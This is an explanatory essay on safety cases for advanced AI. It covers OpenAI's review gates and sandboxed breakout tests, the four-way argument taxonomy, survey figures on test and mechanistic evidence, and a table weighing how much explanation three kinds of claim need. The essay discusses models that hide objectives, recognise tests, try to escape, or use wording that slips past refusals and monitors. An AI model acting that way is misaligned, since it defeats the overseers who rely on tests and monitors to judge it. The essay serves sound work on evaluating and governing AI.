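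By 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. It says it depends on these barriers because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. These requirements are stricter than in September, but OpenAI is still asking for better evidence and more layers of protection rather than a model-level explanation.

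### What AI safety cases contain

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an influential guide to safety cases for advanced AI. They distinguished four kinds of argument, and each needs a different amount of explanation:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests that try hard to bring out its abilities |
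| Control | The model could try, but protections would stop it | Tests in which attackers try to defeat the protections |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't | Evidence about how it will behave when nobody is checking |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | Reasons to trust the advisers |

Developers can support inability and control arguments largely with results, at least while models are not clever enough to hide their abilities. Trustworthiness arguments most need an explanation of how the model itself works, because the model could have hidden objectives. Deference arguments raise the same problem, since the AI advisers they rely on could have hidden objectives too. As models become more capable, inability arguments stop being true and control arguments become harder to test, which leaves developers relying on the two kinds of argument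 that need the most explanation.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that builds on this guide for basing the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, without an argument for why the evidence supports it. A reader of such a case can't tell from the test results what would make them misleading.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to remove each danger if they can, reduce it if they can't, and record who accepted the risk that remains. They give the training against scheming as one example of reducing a risk, after which the developer might accept the rest. If the model had partly learned to recognise the tests, the developer would be accepting a larger risk than it thought, so even a well-organised argument depends on someone having checked why the test results improved.

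In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the most systematic survey of the field, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 112 studies of safety cases and similar arguments, a few of which were not specifically about AI. They sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types. Evidence from tests was used explicitly in 42 studies, and mechanistic evidence in 6. Those figures rise to 46 and 10 with the studies that Lee and colleagues assigned to a type by inference. Their definition of mechanistic evidence includes checking a system's parts separately, so model-level accounts in the strict sense must be rarer still.

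Design-level accounts are much more common than model-level evidence. In 38 of the studies, the argument was that layers of controls or design features together make the system safe. These figures describe research papers collected up to August 2025, and companies' own safety cases may differ. Still, they suggest that developers required to give a design-level account would be doing what many authors already do, while a general requirement for model-level evidence would have them do something few have tried.

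Lee and colleagues also distinguish between limits that developers impose from outside and limits that come from the model itself. "The system cannot connect to the internet" can be an outside limit, which an engineer can check by inspecting the network. "The system never pursues a goal of its own" is a claim about the model. Developers have much less to explain when they can replace a claim about the model with an outside limit.

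The survey found weaknesses unrelated to mechanisms. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. A regulator could ask authors to fix both problems without waiting for advances in interpretability.

### Three claims compared

A reviewer can decide how much explanation to require by asking four questions about a claim. Do chances to fail come up often enough to count? How much harm would a failure do? Would anyone notice it? Will conditions stay stable enough for past results to apply? In the table, a score of 2 means the answer strongly supports relying on results, 1 means it gives some support, and 0 means almost none. The scores are judgements and could change with better information.

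| | A filter blocks rude replies | A model refuses to help make weapons | A model has no hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2: rude replies are common | 1: testers can invent requests, but serious attempts are rare | 0: the objective may matter in only one situation |
| Harm | 2: a failure causes annoyance | 0: a failure could contribute to many deaths | 0: a capable model could do grave harm |
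| Detectability | 2: users see failures and complain | 1: reviewers can recognise a dangerous answer if they look at it | 0: the model may hide the objective |
| Stability | 1: slang and models change, but the company can count again | 0: attackers keep looking for new wordings | 0: new tools or abilities may change what the model does |
| Explanation owed | A short description of the design | A full design-level account, with each step tested, and model-level evidence where the claim depends on the model itself | A model-level account, or a narrower claim and a narrower use |

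Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a 2 for frequency doesn't make up for a 0 for harm. The reviewer can tell from the lowest scores what the explanation has to cover.

Counting is enough for the filter, as it was for the monitor that blocks insults. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day and one in a thousand is still rude after filtering. If the company checks 10,000 replies, it will find about ten rude ones, give or take six. It should also count the polite replies that the filter blocks, since a filter could meet its target by blocking everything written in a particular dialect. Counting would no longer be enough if the company used the same filter for a suicide helpline, where blocking a blunt but urgent reply could lead to a death.

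For safeguards against weapons help, the company should explain the full chain of cause and effect, from what it removed from the training data to what happens when a monitor flags an answer. It should test each step separately and explain why wording that gets past the model's own refusal wouldn't also get past the monitor. If the company claims the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it should show that further training doesn't quickly restore it. It can skip this test and focus on the protections if it assumes the model has the knowledge, as OpenAI's approach allows.

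Model-level evidence is worth collecting here, and the trial Seth and Sankarapu propose would be a reasonable way to do it. Requiring such evidence for every release would be premature until the methods work on the largest models. It would be fair to require more of it from a company with few protections outside the model. A company that publishes its weights has the fewest, because anyone can run the model without the monitor.

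A claim that a large model has no hidden objectives needs an explanation that nobody can provide. The claim is easy to support for a small network that only sorts email, because such a network is too simple to have plans to hide. A company should not make the claim about a model that can plan and recognise tests, but it can report what its researchers searched and how the model behaved in tests.

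Supporters of layered protection would say the company can still release the model, and they may be right. But the company then has to argue that its protections would hold even if the model had a hidden objective. Tests in which a model attacks the protections are good evidence for this only if that model is about as capable as the one being released and is really trying. The company should also limit what the model can do to what its evidence supports. For example, a bank could let such a model prepare payments and have an employee check and send them.
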